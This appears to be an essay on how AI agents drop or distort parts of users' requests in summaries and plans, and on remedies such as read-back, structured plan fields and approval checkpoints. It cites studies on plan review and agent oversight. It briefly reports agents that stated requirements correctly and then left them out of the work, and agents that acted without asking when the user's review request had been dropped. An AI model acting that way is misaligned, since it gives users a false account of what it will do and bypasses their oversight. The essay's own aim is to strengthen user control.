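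The mediator's rules carry similar risks. They require it to remove words such as "actually" and "partial confirmations". This tidies the request, but "yes, I suppose so" is a partial confirmation, and removing it could make a reluctant user seem willing. Another rule replaces "go up based on" with "proportional", which is a stronger claim. A bill can go up based on the number of guests without doubling when the number doubles.

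The AC3 study checked for losses, but only in the agent's messages. The researchers planted one false and one true statement among those messages in each of 126 conversations. The rewrite removed the false statement in 123 conversations, but also removed most of the true ones. Of 66 passages the agent had written itself, five survived.

These gains are therefore compatible with the losses that Salle and colleagues found in coding agents' summaries. The tests consist mostly of tasks with a definite product, such as a database query, and summaries usually keep the part of a request that describes the product. A rewrite that left out Dad's letters would not have scored lower on any of these tests unless the letters affected the answer.

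### Saying it back

*Read-back* means telling the speaker what was understood so that they can correct it. In a related method in medicine, called teach-back, the clinician explains a treatment and then asks the patient to describe it in their own words. A patient who has misunderstood may answer yes to "Do you understand?" but will have trouble explaining when to take the tablets.

Teach-back checks what the patient understood. Michael Weiner and colleagues suggested adding the reverse, in which the clinician tells the patient what the patient has communicated. They argued that the technique is simple and that patients would quickly spot anything the clinician had overlooked. But it would take time from other topics, and they cite a study of American visits in which patients and doctors covered a median of six topics in about 16 minutes. They proposed the technique after finding how much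 the notes left out, and did not test it.

Speakers may not notice everything a summary leaves out. The "Slimmer of the Year", for example, agreed at once with a summary that left out most of the story. People might say yes out of politeness, haste or relief at being roughly understood. Their agreement shows that they had no strong objection to the summary, but it doesn't confirm that the summary is complete.

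Patients who read their own notes can make the same check later, without keeping the clinician waiting. But clinicians in the surveys described earlier said they wrote less, or less candidly, when patients could read their notes. A restatement written for both the speaker and the person doing the work may be less useful to one of them.

If an agent's read-back only repeats "Leave Dad's letters alone", the user can't tell what the agent thinks "alone" means. A paraphrase on its own, such as "Personal correspondence will not be deleted", may weaken the instruction, because it would allow the agent to move the letters. Quoting the instruction and then stating what it rules out would avoid both problems, as in "You said 'Leave Dad's letters alone', so I won't move, rename or delete them."

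### Do people notice what is wrong with a plan?

A plan that the user must approve is a kind of read-back, and it depends on the user reading it critically. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each one. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan.

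The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5. The last column below combines the two groups that couldn't edit.

| Task | Original plan | After people could edit it | Trusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 84% |
| 2 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 84% |
| 3 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 94% |
| 4 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 96% |
| 5 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 85% |
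| 6 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones. Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but their changes made the sound plans worse and clearly improved only one of the flawed ones. In that plan, a single step contained two payments, and the agent always missed one unless someone intervened. People also used the delete-step button 394 times and the add-step button 183 times. The plans' wordiness may partly explain that difference, but it isn't encouraging for a method that relies on people to restore what's missing.

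The study doesn't quite show whether users notice omissions. The flawed plans covered the main requirements but got steps or details wrong, and participants worked from a task description someone else had written. A person reviewing a plan for their own family's folder has more at stake and may remember the letters. A better test would be to collect people's own requests, remove one item from each plan and see who notices.

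One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", which may help explain why review can be shallow. But developers often did read plans to see whether the agent had understood the request, and paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. A read-back needs someone to check that the request was understood, and the user is better placed than anyone else to do that.

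Approving a plan can also create false confidence. One developer barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the plan. Another watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of its work. A user who approves a plan that mentions Dad's letters still can't be sure the agent will leave them alone.

A second check, just before a risky step, can catch some of these failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lets users edit the plan beforehand and approve important actions such as payments. Agents can't be relied on to add this check themselves. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents usually asked before acting when the user had wanted to review first, but they asked in only 16% of runs when the user had told them to go ahead. If the plan leaves out the user's request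 to review, the agent may well act without asking.

People tire of approval requests, so more of them don't always help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that how closely people watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

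### Practices that can be combined

No study described here tested all of these practices together. The evidence for some of them comes from summaries, handoffs or medical notes, and may not apply to an agent's first plan.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep the user's words beside the plan | Partly tested: keeping messages word for word helped in one coding session, but nobody tested whether it helps users review a plan |
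| Give exclusions and process instructions their own fields | Tested in summaries, with mixed results, and in handoffs, where restoring the lost fields stopped the forbidden actions |
| Record doubt as doubt | Proposed |
| Show what the agent assumed | Proposed by Felder and colleagues and built into a spreadsheet prototype |
| Update the requirements when the user changes their mind | Tested: it helped, though plain recaps did about as well |
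| Check the plan against a list of what the user said | Tested on medical notes: it found more omissions than a general check but still missed most |
| Read the request back | Proposed for clinicians by Weiner and colleagues |
| Keep limits in force when the plan changes | Proposed in *Let the Agent Do It?* |

Keeping the user's words protects against omissions, but the IntentFlux results suggest that an agent does worse when it can see abandoned ideas, even when it also has a correct list of what still applies. One compromise is to keep every message where the user and the agent can look it up, but put only the quotations that still apply into the plan. The agent should then note what it has set aside, for example "Subfolders by year: replaced by subfolders by person", so the user can object if it has mistaken an afterthought for a change of mind.

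For the original folder request, a plan that followed these practices might look like this:

| Field | Plan |
|---|---|
| Request | The user's full message, word for word |
| Purpose | Mum's solicitor has to find things in the folder by Thursday |
| Do not touch | "Leave Dad's letters alone": no moving, renaming or deleting |
| Ask first | Delete nothing until the user has approved a list |
| Uncertain | There may be duplicates, and the user isn't sure about clearing them out |
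| Assumed | One list of possible deletions will be easier than many separate questions, because the user dreads opening the folder |
| Not known | Which papers the solicitor needs |
| Steps | 1. Find out which papers the solicitor needs. 2. Put those papers in a clearly named subfolder. 3. Sort the rest, except Dad's letters. 4. List possible duplicates for approval. |

This is longer than the three-step plan the agent first offered, and a user in a hurry may read only the top, so the fields about what not to touch and when to ask should come before the steps. Where the software allows it, the agent could also ask the user which files are Dad's letters and make them read-only before it starts. The letters would then be safe even if a later summary dropped the instruction or the user approved the plan without reading it.
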